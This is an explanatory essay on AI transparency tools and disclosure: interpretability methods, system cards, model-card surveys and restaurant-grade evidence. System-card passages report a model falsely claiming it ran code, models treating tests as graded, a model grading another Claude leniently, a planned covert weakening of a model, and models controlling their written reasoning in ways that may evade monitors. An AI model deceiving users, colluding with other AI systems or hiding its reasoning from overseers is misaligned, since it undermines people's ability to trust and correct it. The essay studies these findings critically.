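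Some software searches for a similar case with a better outcome and reports the difference, for example that the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been £3,000 higher. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. Some versions consider only things a person can change, which excludes factors such as age. Kumar and colleagues note that these methods, unlike SHAP, are designed to help people get a different result.

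A what-if dashboard is a convenient way to test a model's behaviour, so it has the weakness that the builders of other tools hope to overcome. Ten inputs with five settings each produce nearly ten million combinations, and a user will try only a handful. Users can also create an applicant who could not exist by moving one slider and leaving the rest unchanged. Even a realistic change shows only how the model would score a different application form. For example, an applicant who earned more by taking a new job would also have a shorter employment record, which might lower the score.

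### Feature dashboards

Scoring each word in a language model's input would leave out most of what happens between the prompt and the answer. For each word or part of a word, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers called an activation. The individual numbers usually mean little to a person. A sparse autoencoder, which is a separate network, rewrites the list as a combination of a few patterns, called features, that people may find easier to understand.

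The autoencoder scores how strongly each feature is present. It keeps a small number of features and sets the rest to zero, then adds the kept features together in proportion to their scores to rebuild the original list. During training, the software adjusts the features so that the rebuilt list is as close as possible to the original. One public autoencoder for Pythia-70M, a small language model, keeps 16 of its 32,768 features at a time.

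To make a feature dashboard, researchers run a large amount of text through the model and collect the passages that most strongly activate one feature. A person or another language model reads the passages and writes a label for the feature, such as "harmful requests".

The dashboard shows when the feature was active but not when it should have been active and wasn't. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for such cases in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 passages that activated the feature and asked for ten similar new ones. They then checked how many of the new passages also activated the feature.

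Most features did well, but of the 1,347 whose passages had a clear common theme, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that responded to no more than a fifth. To check that the new passages were similar to the originals, Tian and colleagues asked people to judge 62 that had failed to activate a feature. The judges rated 79% of them indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for genuine activating passages.

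With only ten new passages per feature, luck could account for some of the 82. A feature that responds to 70% of similar passages would score five or fewer about 15% of the time. Luck is a much less likely explanation for the worst 23. The study may also understate the problem, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that stopped responding when they shortened the original passages. They excluded about four-fifths of the 10,000 features they sampled, and they warn that the rest may be simpler than average.

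A company that used a "harmful requests" feature as an alarm could therefore miss many harmful requests, and its dashboard would not show that it had missed them. One known cause is that a specific feature can activate in place of a general one. For example, a mathematics feature may not activate on an algebra problem because a separate algebra feature does. Tian and colleagues found that autoencoders with more features had lower average sensitivity, so using a larger autoencoder may not solve the problem.

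Two autoencoders trained on the same model can also produce different features. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, trained several on Pythia-70M from different random starting points. Only a fifth of the features from one run corresponded to a single feature from another. As with the COMPAS models, two teams could do careful work and publish different accounts of the same system.

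These results are a reason to check a feature before relying on it, and Tian and colleagues offer their test as a way to do so. A dashboard could show a sensitivity score beside each label. This would be an improvement, although the score would cover only cases similar to those the researchers had already found.

### Attribution graphs

A feature dashboard describes one feature at a time, while an attribution graph shows how features combine to produce an answer to one prompt. For a question about the capital of France, the graph might have an arrow from the word "France" to a feature for French places, and another from that feature to the answer "Paris".

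Circuit Tracer, a widely used method, begins by building a replacement model. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, the replacement keeps the original model's attention, which moves information between words, but swaps the other main part of each layer for a network that does roughly the same calculation with features like those above. Researchers then run the prompt and record which features are active. The words of the prompt, the active features and the possible outputs become points on the graph.

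The software then draws arrows between the points. As *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) explains, an arrow's weight is the activity of the first feature multiplied by its direct influence on the second. If a feature has an activity of 2.0 and a direct influence of 0.3 on another, the arrow between them has a weight of 0.6. The full graph is usually too large to read, so researchers remove weak connections, group similar features and add labels.

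Each of these steps can introduce errors. The replacement model only approximates the original, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that the graph may cover only part of the mechanism. *DifFRACT* (2026) points out that a graph can also match the replacement model but be wrong about the original. Its researchers made attribution graphs for an image generator, switched off individual features in the original model, and compared the effects with the graphs' predictions. They concluded that their graphs were about as faithful as earlier ones for a language model, but the 86 results they examined came from their own case studies, so the graphs may do worse on other images.

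Li's November 2026 study found that attribution graphs can be wrong about the effect of a change when an autoencoder keeps a fixed number of features, as many do. The graph is calculated as if the same features stay selected after the change. Suppose an autoencoder keeps the top two features, and three features score 0.50, 0.40 and 0.39. A researcher switches off a feature in the previous layer, and the 0.40 falls to 0.38. The graph predicts a tiny change. But the second feature is no longer in the top two, so its value drops from 0.40 to zero, and the third feature's value rises from zero to 0.39.

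In five pairs of public autoencoders, switching off one feature changed which features were selected in the next layer 74% to 89% of the time. Li measured the graphs' errors on a scale where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is no better than predicting no change. On the main pair, the standard graph had a median error of 0.739. When Li corrected the graph by selecting the top features again after each change, the error fell to 0.121.

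The correction made the graph worse at predicting what the model would do. Li tested both graphs on subject–verb agreement, using each to predict how switching off a feature would change the model's preference for the correct verb. The average error was 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.285 for the corrected one, which was worse than the 0.237 from predicting no change at all. According to Li, the features entering and leaving exaggerate the real change in the model's activation. The part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to capture also changes and cancels the excess, but the test held that part fixed.

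A graph can therefore be accurate about features and misleading about behaviour, or the reverse, so calling it "faithful" means little without specifying what it is supposed to predict. Li's results come from small models and one language task, and they concern pairs of autoencoders, not Circuit Tracer's replacement models. The problem was also much smaller for an autoencoder that keeps every feature with a positive score, where the standard graph's error was 0.075.

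Li recommends rerunning the model to find out how an intervention changes the features. This gives an exact answer and, for the number of interventions researchers would typically make on one passage, took less than a third as long as the corrected graph. The graph is then most useful for choosing which features to test. This is a more modest role than showing people how a model thinks, but it could still save an auditor from searching through thousands of features.

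### What the public sees in a system card

Like the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports findings about the model's internal activity. These findings come from a natural language autoencoder, the tool that helped explain the Russian answers.

It consists of two language models, both based on the model under study. The first writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt version is close to the original, on the theory that a good description must contain the important information. The versions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

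This training does not directly reward true descriptions, and the tool's descriptions sometimes include false details. Given a passage about a royal dynasty, it might name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true when it appears in the descriptions at several neighbouring words. They therefore look for repeated themes and check important findings by other methods.

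In one check, Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, and the tool's description suggested that the model planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, turned it back into an activation and used the difference to alter the model's internal activity. The model changed its rhyme to match only about half the time, but this is still decent evidence that the description captured something the model was using.

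For the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic gave the tool to an AI investigator based on Claude, which read transcripts and looked for places where the model's internal activity differed from what it had written. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed them. The card lists ten kinds of behaviour, including leaving out a caveat that the model considered important and deciding on a harmful action before appearing to reason about it. Anthropic concluded that none of the ten indicated a significant problem with the model's aims.

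The card describes two of the ten in detail. In one, a user asked for help with a browser game, and the model wrote two versions of the computer opponent. It claimed that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", but it could not run code in that conversation. The tool's description of the model's activity at that point included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". In the other, the model talked for many simulated months with someone who had become dependent on it. It behaved well, but the tool repeatedly described the conversation as a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading.

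These examples differ in how much a reader can check. A reader can see from the conversation that the claim about the game is false, and the tool adds only that the model apparently represented it as false. In the emotional-support conversation, almost all the evidence comes from the tool, so a reader has to trust that its descriptions were accurate and that Anthropic chose a representative selection.

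The card also gives no figures for how common the ten behaviours are, and could not easily do so, because Anthropic mostly examined conversations that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning. All the activations came from an early version of the model, so some of the behaviours may have become rarer or more common before release. Claude models also did much of the analysis. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 grades bad behaviour 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when told that another Claude was responsible. The difference is small, but it is a reason for someone else to repeat the analysis.

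Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their code and versions of the tool for several open models, with a website where anyone can try them. Outsiders can therefore test the method, but they cannot currently use it on Mythos 5.1 or read the rest of the flagged conversations. Anthropic's November card for Mythos 5.2 again has a section on the model's internals, as Mowshowitz notes. But even expert readers would need access to the model's activations, as well as the card, to check whether Anthropic has interpreted its own model correctly.

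## The view that disclosure fails unless it is built for a particular reader

Arguments for model cards and interpretability displays assume that people outside the company can make use of what they see. *Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) questions that assumption. It describes the reasoning behind most calls for transparency as a series of steps, in which people observe a system, gain insight, and use that insight to govern it. It then lists ten ways this process can fail.

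Publishing evidence of a bad practice may shame a company into stopping, but only if the company is vulnerable to shame. Ananny and Crawford's example is data brokers, companies that trade in personal information and have so far withstood calls to open up. An organisation can also hide things by disclosing too much. If someone asks for its records, it can print all of them and leave the reader to search hundreds of reams of paper for the page that matters. When a system keeps learning, even its full code and training data would show only how it worked at one moment.

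Ananny and Crawford also think that looking inside an algorithm may not explain its effects, because these depend on the people and organisations around it. For example, a hospital's model for ranking emergency patients might be fairly accurate but still cause deaths because managers discourage nurses from overruling it. Neither an error rate nor a feature dashboard would reveal this pressure on nurses. Ananny and Crawford recommend looking across the whole system, including its people, and asking who has the power to change it.

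Part of the argument is dated. Ananny and Crawford cite Google's photo app, which labelled Black people as gorillas, as a case where engineers with complete access could not say precisely where the fault lay. Anthropic's researchers have since traced a language model's unexpected Russian answers to particular training examples. But better tools for finding faults don't help a reader who can't get them fixed. The article is theoretical, so it can't show how often disclosure fails.

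*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) examines rules that make a better-informed party, such as a lender or a surgeon, give standard information to someone who has to make a choice. The two law professors found several hundred such rules in the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois, including rules on payday loans, caskets and the sale of dogs. After surveying research on how these rules perform, they concluded that mandated disclosure "chronically fails to accomplish its purpose". They accept that information can help people decide, but argue that mandated disclosure rarely can, because lawmakers, companies and readers would each have to get a long series of difficult things right.

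### How more information can leave readers knowing less

In the 1950s the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon argued that people do not compare every option and choose the best, as economists usually assumed, because they lack the time, information and mental capacity. He called this bounded rationality. Instead, people satisfice, which means they stop looking once they find something good enough. Fung and colleagues build on the same idea and consider it reasonable for people to limit the time and attention they spend on a decision.

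If readers satisfice, they can learn less from a longer document. Suppose a buyer reads ten statements in a model card, chosen roughly at random, and then stops. If the card has 20 statements and four of them matter to this buyer, the buyer will on average read two that matter. The developer then expands the card to 100 statements, eight of which matter. The card now has twice as many useful statements, but the buyer will on average read only 0.8 of them. In general, if m of a card's n statements matter to a reader who reads k of them, that reader can expect to read k × m/n that matter. Any addition that lowers m/n reduces what this reader learns, even if the addition is true and valuable to someone else.

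A relevant statement can also do harm if it comes first. The model described earlier has an error rate of 7.5% overall but 30% for the smaller group. A buyer who wants at least 90% accuracy and sees only the rates for each group will learn that the model falls short for the smaller group. If the developer adds the overall figure at the top of the card, the buyer may see 92.5% accuracy, decide it is good enough and stop reading before the breakdown.

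These examples depend on people reading at random or from the top. With a good index, or a chatbot that finds the right passage, a reader could learn more from a long card than from a short one. The theory therefore needs testing, and researchers have looked for satisficing among practitioners who use interpretability tools.

### Ignored, misread or used to shift responsibility

Critics who call disclosure a failure may mean that people ignore it, that people misread it, or that it moves responsibility from the maker to the reader. These claims need different evidence and call for different remedies.

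The evidence that people ignore disclosures is strongest for standard contracts. Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe an experiment in which PC Pitstop, a website for computer enthusiasts, included a clause in its software licence promising $1,000 to a user who responded to it. Nobody responded until four months and 3,000 downloads later. In a more systematic study that they cite, roughly one person in 1,000 scrolled through a website's terms before agreeing, and those readers spent a median of 29 seconds on the page.

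Shortening one document may not help much. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, distinguishes overload, when a single disclosure contains too much, from accumulation, when people face too many disclosures. Bubb (2015), reviewing Ben-Shahar and Schneider's book in *TMI?*, notes that each new disclosure draws attention away from earlier ones. Even a one-page model card competes with everything else its reader could read. Still, the contract studies probably apply better to ordinary chatbot users than to a hospital's purchasing staff, who are paid to read documents and can refuse to buy.

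People who do read a disclosure can still misunderstand it. American lenders must state an annual percentage rate, and Ben-Shahar and Schneider report that most consumers apply it to the original loan, although a borrower who repays monthly owes less as the year goes on. Someone who borrows $1,200 at 10% and repays it in twelve equal monthly instalments pays about $66 in interest, but applying the 10% to the full $1,200 gives $120, almost double. The confusion arose even though Congress had debated the law requiring this rate for eight years.

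More explanation has limited benefits. In another study that Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite, researchers mailed people information about how their health plans paid doctors, then phoned to quiz them and go over it again. Participants learned a good deal, but most still could not answer more than half of the questions correctly.

Disclosure can shift responsibility to readers even when they fully understand it. American employers must provide data sheets on the hazardous chemicals in their workplaces. Fung and colleagues cite a study in which workers understood only about 60% of the sheets' contents. But they also note that the requirement has had little impact partly because many workers find it daunting to change jobs or to persuade managers to use different chemicals. A clearer sheet would inform such workers better without reducing their exposure, while the employer could point out that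 it had warned them.

Ananny and Crawford object that transparency places "a tremendous burden on individuals" to find information and work out what it means. An essay in The Regulatory Review describes disclosure as a fig leaf that covers a failure to regulate. A developer who writes "not for medical use" in a model card gives hospitals a useful warning, but also has a defence ready if a hospital uses the model on patients anyway. Researchers could test how much that defence matters by checking whether courts and regulators are more lenient towards companies that published a warning.

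Ben-Shahar and Schneider's overall verdict is probably too sweeping. *Defending Disclosure*, another essay in The Regulatory Review, argues that they ignore many situations in which mandatory disclosure seems to work. The law professor Richard Craswell uses their article to illustrate the danger of analysing disclosure laws without considering each law's purpose. A law meant to push companies into improving their products, for instance, could succeed even if few customers understood the disclosures. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also concentrate on people making unfamiliar choices, often only once, while some readers of model cards compare AI models for a living.

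### Disclosure built around a decision

Fung and colleagues also began their research as sceptics, but changed their minds because some of the policies they studied clearly worked. They argue that disclosure succeeds when people use the new information in choices they already make. The information must be worth the effort of using, make sense to the reader, and be available when and where the reader is deciding. A restaurant grade has little value in a town with one restaurant. Figures on pollution from nearby factories would help home buyers more in an estate agent's office than in a government database.

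Simplifying information does not guarantee that anyone can use it. In 2002 the US government introduced a colour-coded ranking of terrorist threats. The colours were easy to read, but when the government announced a higher threat level, millions of Americans did not know what to do.

Disclosure may change people's choices without achieving its aim. Fung and colleagues distinguish policies that have effects from those that are effective. If nutrition labels lead shoppers to choose biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat, the labels have changed behaviour without reducing heart disease.

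Weil and colleagues argue that a government should look for a tool other than disclosure in some situations, such as when a risk has no agreed measure or when nobody can explain it clearly to the public. When a hazard is unacceptable whatever consumers choose, as with mercury in food, a ban may work better. Model cards can report some faults in agreed units, such as error rates for each group. Developers have no comparable measure of whether a model's aims match theirs, so the part of a system card that covers those aims is much harder to build around a buyer's decision.

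### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station aired hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display their health inspection grade on a card in the window, starting in January 1998. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but now diners could see the result as they decided where to eat. The cards became the leading example of targeted transparency.

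*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) combined inspection results with tax and hospital records. Before the grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A took in about 5% more than they would have with a B. Jin and Leslie estimated that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5% and cut hospital admissions for food-related illness by 20%. The Transparency Policy Project, which Fung and colleagues set up, reports that the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% when the programme began to 83% by 2003.

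Inspectors might have become more generous once a low grade could cost a restaurant money, so Jin and Leslie used the fall in illness in the hospital figures to argue that kitchens had become cleaner. Nearly 30 other places, from New York City to South Korea, later adopted restaurant grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators had cited the illness result in 61% of the debates it identified.

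Ho and colleagues discovered a problem with that result while planning a trial of restaurant grades in and around Seattle. Jin and Leslie had compared hospital admissions in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues used records going back to 1983 and found that southern California had suffered one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in state history, and that admissions in Los Angeles had peaked in 1994 and were already falling before the grade cards appeared. When they applied the original method to southern Californian counties that had not changed their grading rules, they found almost the same apparent effect.

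They also corrected the statistical model and added campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning that Jin and Leslie had left out. With both changes, the estimated effect of compulsory cards for 1995–1999 was about 10% fewer admissions, with a margin of error from roughly 23% fewer to 6% more. That range includes both no effect and the original 20%. In a summary of their research, Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the improved methods could miss even a substantial effect.

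Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply to the new study, stood by their conclusion. They still found a clear decline compared with central and northern California, though not compared with the rest of southern California. They suggested that the cards might have had benefits outside the county. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that the evidence for an effect disappears with just two more years of earlier data. They also pointed out that benefits in other counties would undermine the original study, which used those counties for comparison.

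| What should happen | Jin and Leslie's 2003 finding | After the challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Customers respond to grades | An A brings in about 5% more revenue than a B | Not re-examined |
| Restaurants get better scores | Scores rise by about 5% | Not re-examined, but lenient inspectors might explain some of the rise |
| Fewer people fall ill | Hospital admissions fall by 20% | Longer records do not support it |

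The Los Angeles case is therefore good evidence that a well-placed disclosure can change what customers do. It is weaker evidence that companies improved, because Jin and Leslie relied mainly on the hospital figures to answer the worry about lenient inspectors. That worry is serious. In *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho (2012) studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and concluded that differences between inspectors made New York's grades unreliable. An AI developer that grades its own model has a stronger reason to be lenient than a public inspector does.

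A later project in San Francisco supports the idea that placement matters. According to *Digitizing Disclosure*, adding the city's hygiene scores to the review site Yelp reduced purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to the others. An alert shown only for the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%. Restaurants that received an alert were also less likely to get a second one.

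Leslie doubted that the restaurant result would apply everywhere. In an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), Leslie gave the example of a report card for health insurers. Some customers want the cheapest insurer and others want the best care, so a single grade would not mean the same thing to everyone. Insurers might also change their behaviour to suit the grading criteria. Grading a general-purpose language model poses the same difficulty, because a bank and a novelist want different things from it.

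### Starting from the audience

If one grade can't serve everyone, a company could publish different documents for different readers. In the September opinion article *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue that AI companies should identify a report's readers, and the decisions those readers have to make, before writing it. Investors allocating money need to know about financial risks, while governments making policy need to know about effects on society. A model's benchmark scores may help researchers and customers but are unlikely to mean much to investors or policymakers.

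Allison-Hope and Wallace borrow a test from financial reporting, where information is "material" if leaving it out or misstating it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's main users. By this test, a model's weakness in Spanish is material to a charity planning a Spanish-language helpline. They also want companies to report on a regular schedule and in standard formats so that readers can compare them.

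Their example of a report with a clear audience is Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report*, which describes misuse the company has disrupted. One case involved a surveillance system monitoring roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Anthropic publishes these reports to help governments, security teams and other AI developers spot similar threats, and these readers can act on a specific case.

Both writers have a stake in the subject. Wallace works for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and campaigners, and Allison-Hope is a consultant whose clients include it. Their article discusses the Partnership's own draft recommendations on what companies should disclose. They acknowledge these ties, which don't make their argument wrong. But they base it on their decades of work on sustainability reporting, and do not test whether readers make better decisions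 with reports written for a particular audience. Much of that work concerns investors, who can respond to a fault by selling their shares, which does not necessarily get it fixed.

*Transparent to whom?*, a 2018 article, had already argued the general point that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience. This is harder for a company to provide than a well-designed report, because the critics have to come from outside the company.

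### A record for readers nobody foresaw

Anyone who designs a document for a known reader has to leave things out, and some of what they omit may matter to someone else. The dispute over restaurant grades is a good example for defenders of broad disclosure. To check whether the grades reduced illness, Ho and colleagues used hospital records starting in 1983 and counts of salmonella cases starting in 1964. The officials who recorded those cases could not have foreseen an argument about grade cards, which first appeared in restaurant windows in 1998. Nobody could have done this check if the county had kept only the letter grades.

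Ho calls for "transparency about transparency" and argues that detailed inspection data lets outside experts examine how well a food-safety programme works and explain the results to consumers. Readers of the full system card for Fable 5 objected to Anthropic's plan to covertly weaken the model for some AI researchers. A short guide for typical customers might well have omitted that plan. A broad record may also give companies more reason to fix problems before publishing, because they can't predict which detail will attract attention.

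But a general record can take a long time to become useful. Ho and colleagues note that nearly 15 years passed before anyone re-examined the illness finding, partly because hospital data is hard to obtain. In the meantime, New York City allocated $3.2 million to introduce restaurant grades. AI developers may replace a model within months, so if researchers take years to find a fault in its records, the fault will already have done most of its damage.

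A developer can publish both a summary for a particular reader and the full results behind it. Fung and colleagues count a rating as transparency only if the public can also see the facts behind it, and in Los Angeles the letter grade in a restaurant's window summarises a detailed inspection. A hospital could receive a single page on how a model performs for its patients, with the full test results available to researchers. Most people at the hospital would probably read only that page, so whoever writes it would decide what they learn.

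## What published model cards contain and whether they can be compared

Someone writing a one-page summary for a hospital can use only what the developer has published. Developers have posted a huge number of model cards, so researchers can tally what they contain.

### Cards on model-sharing websites

The largest count of model cards comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models for download. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 74,970 models on the site on 1 October 2022. About 43% (32,111) had a model card. These models accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so most people downloading a model could have read something about it first.

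Liang and colleagues used software to search the cards for keywords associated with each section, so a mention of CO2 counted as a section on environmental impact.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards for the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

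Most model cards described how the model was trained. Fewer than one in five had a section on limitations, and even fewer had one on evaluation, although a buyer would need both. The share of cards describing training was rising, while the shares covering limitations and evaluation were falling.

The environmental impact section was filled in least often, in only 2% of cards, and model-building software seems to have written about 85% of those sections automatically. Readers still get the information, but a filled-in section is then poor evidence that the developer thought about environmental impact.

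Many of the other sections contained little information. Only 26.9% of the evaluation sections, or about 4% of all the cards, reported results such as accuracy scores, although the software used to sort sentences by topic may have missed results in tables. The results usually covered the whole test set, without the separate error rates for each group that Mitchell and colleagues had asked for. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89% of the limitations sections included a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model is "not intended for production", from which readers can't learn what specifically to be careful about.

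These figures are now four years old. In April 2025, Mehraj, Cao and colleagues did a smaller and more careful study, *AI Model Cards* (2025), reading 90 cards in full. They took the cards of the most popular models on each site, with 50 from Hugging Face, 20 from Kaggle (another site for sharing models) and ten each from Nvidia's and Google's catalogues.

| Information | Cards that included it, out of 90 |
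|---|---|
| Basic description of the model | 85 |
| Intended use | 69 |
| Training data | 39 |
| Limitations | 38 |
| Test results | 36 |
| Bias | 23 |
| Possible misuse | 15 |
| Safety | 13 |
| Privacy | 8 |

The five cards without a basic description were mostly empty. Counting the intended-use sections overstates how useful they were, because they often focused on how to run the model rather than what it was for.

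In this sample, 42% of the cards covered limitations and 40% gave test results. The figures for the most downloaded models in 2022 were 39% and 47%. The two studies chose and counted cards differently, so small differences between their figures are not meaningful, but there is no sign that cards for popular models had become much more complete.

Counts like these also depend heavily on the criteria used. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found that more than 90% included evaluation metrics, over twice the share that included test results in the 90-card review. Different samples might explain some of the gap, but a card can also name a metric without giving the reader much information. The *Atlas* likewise found that cards rarely do more than mention safety, bias and limitations. Fewer than 20% of its cards discussed interpretability in any detail, so Anthropic's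 system cards are unusual in including findings about internal activity.

The content of a model card depends largely on who made the model. Mehraj and colleagues found that Nvidia's cards described training data, privacy and safety in some depth, while Kaggle's offered little beyond a description and instructions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found the same pattern in cards for models that anyone can download and modify. The safety topics in a card were more closely related to the developer than to the model's popularity or technical features.

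That study also criticises safety sections that give general warnings, such as "may generate harmful content", without explaining how the developer tested the model or what went wrong. The problem gets worse when one company builds on another's model, because buyers often cannot tell whether the new model's safety behaviour comes from the seller or the original developer.

### What the largest companies disclose

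Hugging Face hosts models from both hobbyists and large companies, while the Foundation Model Transparency Index covers only major developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. The index's third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies.

The Index has 100 yes-or-no questions, each worth one point. Thirty-four concern what went into the model, such as training data and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including tests of its abilities and risks, and 36 concern what happens after release, such as who uses it and how the company enforces its rules. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. Each company could then correct its entry or disclose more, which raised the average score by nearly ten points.

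The final average was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66, two smaller companies that sell mainly to businesses. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. Midjourney and xAI came last with 14 each.

The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell sharply in 2025. Much of the fall comes from changes in the Index. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed exactly the same, and the researchers made several others stricter. The companies also changed, and the four that joined in 2025 averaged only 21.5. The nine that appeared in both 2024 and 2025 fell by just five or six points on average, though IBM and Writer improved a great deal, while Meta lost 29 points and Mistral lost 37.

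Some companies did begin to withhold facts they had previously disclosed. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much data it had trained on. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's own summary of the project, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

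The answers on testing are the most relevant to someone choosing a model.

| Disclosure | Tests of ability | Tests of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Company tested the model before release and published results with it | 12 of 13 | 4 of 13 |
| Company also published the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests | 2 of 13 | 1 of 13 |

Good results on ability tests help sell a model, but Wan and colleagues suggest that publishing risks could expose a company to lawsuits. Outsiders could repeat very few of the ability or risk tests.

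None of the 13 adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model may reproduce answers it was trained on, which would inflate its score. For example, a test might have 500 questions, 100 of which were in the training data. If the model gets all 100 right and 60% of the other 400, it scores 68%. A buyer whose questions are new should expect 60%, but can't work this out from the published score.

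Companies earn points in the Index for disclosing information, whether or not it is true or any reader can use it. For example, IBM listed safety scores for one of its models, including 0.87 for deception, and noted that higher is better. A hospital learns little from that number without knowing how deception was tested. IBM's score of 95 in the Index does not mean that its models are safer than Anthropic's, or even that its documents are more useful to a particular buyer, since companies also earn points for disclosing their water use and organisation charts.

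A company's score partly reflects how much effort it put into the Index. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, while the six whose reports the researchers compiled averaged 25. Companies that wrote their own reports could disclose new information, though those that declined to write one may also be more secretive in general.

While compiling those six reports, the researchers searched for information themselves and also had an AI agent search. For the average company, the agent found information they had overlooked on 13 of the 100 questions and missed information they had found on eight. It did best with facts scattered across many documents, but it also returned irrelevant material that an expert had to weed out. The researchers had written the questions and spent weeks looking for the answers, so an ordinary buyer would probably miss far more than they did.

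The results give some support to the idea that companies disclose more when a particular reader needs the information. Companies selling mainly to businesses averaged 68, more than double the average for companies that also sell to the public. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business building on a model takes on some of its risks and therefore asks harder questions. But only four companies sold mainly to businesses, and one of them, Amazon, scored 39.

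### Hundreds of thousands of words

Hugging Face model cards averaged 191 words in 2022. The system cards that large AI companies now publish are more than a hundred times longer. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 model and system cards, containing about 476,000 words in total, for *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, a September post in the newsletter Free Systems.

The collection's 22 documents average around 21,600 words each, but Campsie and colleagues give an average of 30,700 because they count only the system cards. At that length, the collection can include at most 15 system cards, so at least seven of the documents must be shorter model cards. If there were exactly 15, the other seven documents would average only about 2,200 words. An average system card takes more than two hours to read at 240 words a minute.

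Model cards also differ in purpose. Some mainly report results from capability tests, while others give more space to safety or to the decision to release the model. The number of measurements might range from a handful to dozens, depending on the company. The first Grok model with an extensive card was xAI's Grok 4.6, which came out in August 2026.

Campsie and colleagues tried to fit the most useful parts of each release onto something the size of a Pokémon card. Free Systems' *Model Cards* website now has 28 of these trading cards, covering models from nine companies. The card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gives it a capability rating of 99 and lists its scores on individual tests. A short description highlights its results in advanced mathematics and unfamiliar games, but says its business-process tests "still leave substantial work unfinished". The trading card also gives the length of its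 source, about 28,000 words.

This is a good way to decide which long document to open. It is riskier for choosing a model, because somebody else has decided which few facts out of 28,000 words matter. The rating of 99 is little help to a company that wants Astra for business processes, an area where the description reports a weakness. Scores in a matching format may also look more comparable than they are, since the companies may have run their tests differently.

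### Comparing two system cards

OpenAI's card for Astra and Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 both report how well the model can control what appears in its written reasoning. Developers check that reasoning for signs of bad behaviour, so a model that can control it may be able to hide them.

| | Anthropic, on Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI, on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with | Earlier Claude models | GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor |
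| Finding | Better at controlling its reasoning than all but one of them | Better at controlling its reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information |
| Company's conclusion | Weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor | The model is harder to monitor |

The problem is probably growing at both companies, but these findings don't show which of the two models is harder to monitor, because each company compared its model only with its own earlier ones. In a made-up example, Sol controls its reasoning in 10% of attempts and Astra in 30%, while an earlier Claude does so in 40% and Mythos 5.1 in 45%. Astra has changed more, but Mythos 5.1 controls its reasoning more often. Ranking the real models would require scores for both on the same questions, under the same conditions.

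Scores on the same benchmark (a standard test) may not be comparable. Campsie and colleagues found that companies may use different versions of a benchmark, include different tasks, or let the model reason for longer before it answers. Companies may also use different scaffolding, the software that gives the model tools and lets it try again.

In one of its corrections to the Fable 5 card, Anthropic said that the model had done best at "high effort", not "max effort", on Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. A company that tested a rival model only at its highest setting might therefore underestimate it.

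In the following invented case, two companies use the same benchmark of 500 programming tasks.

| | Model A's card | Model B's card |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks included | 500 | 450, because 50 would not run on the company's computers |
| Attempts at each task | One | Four |
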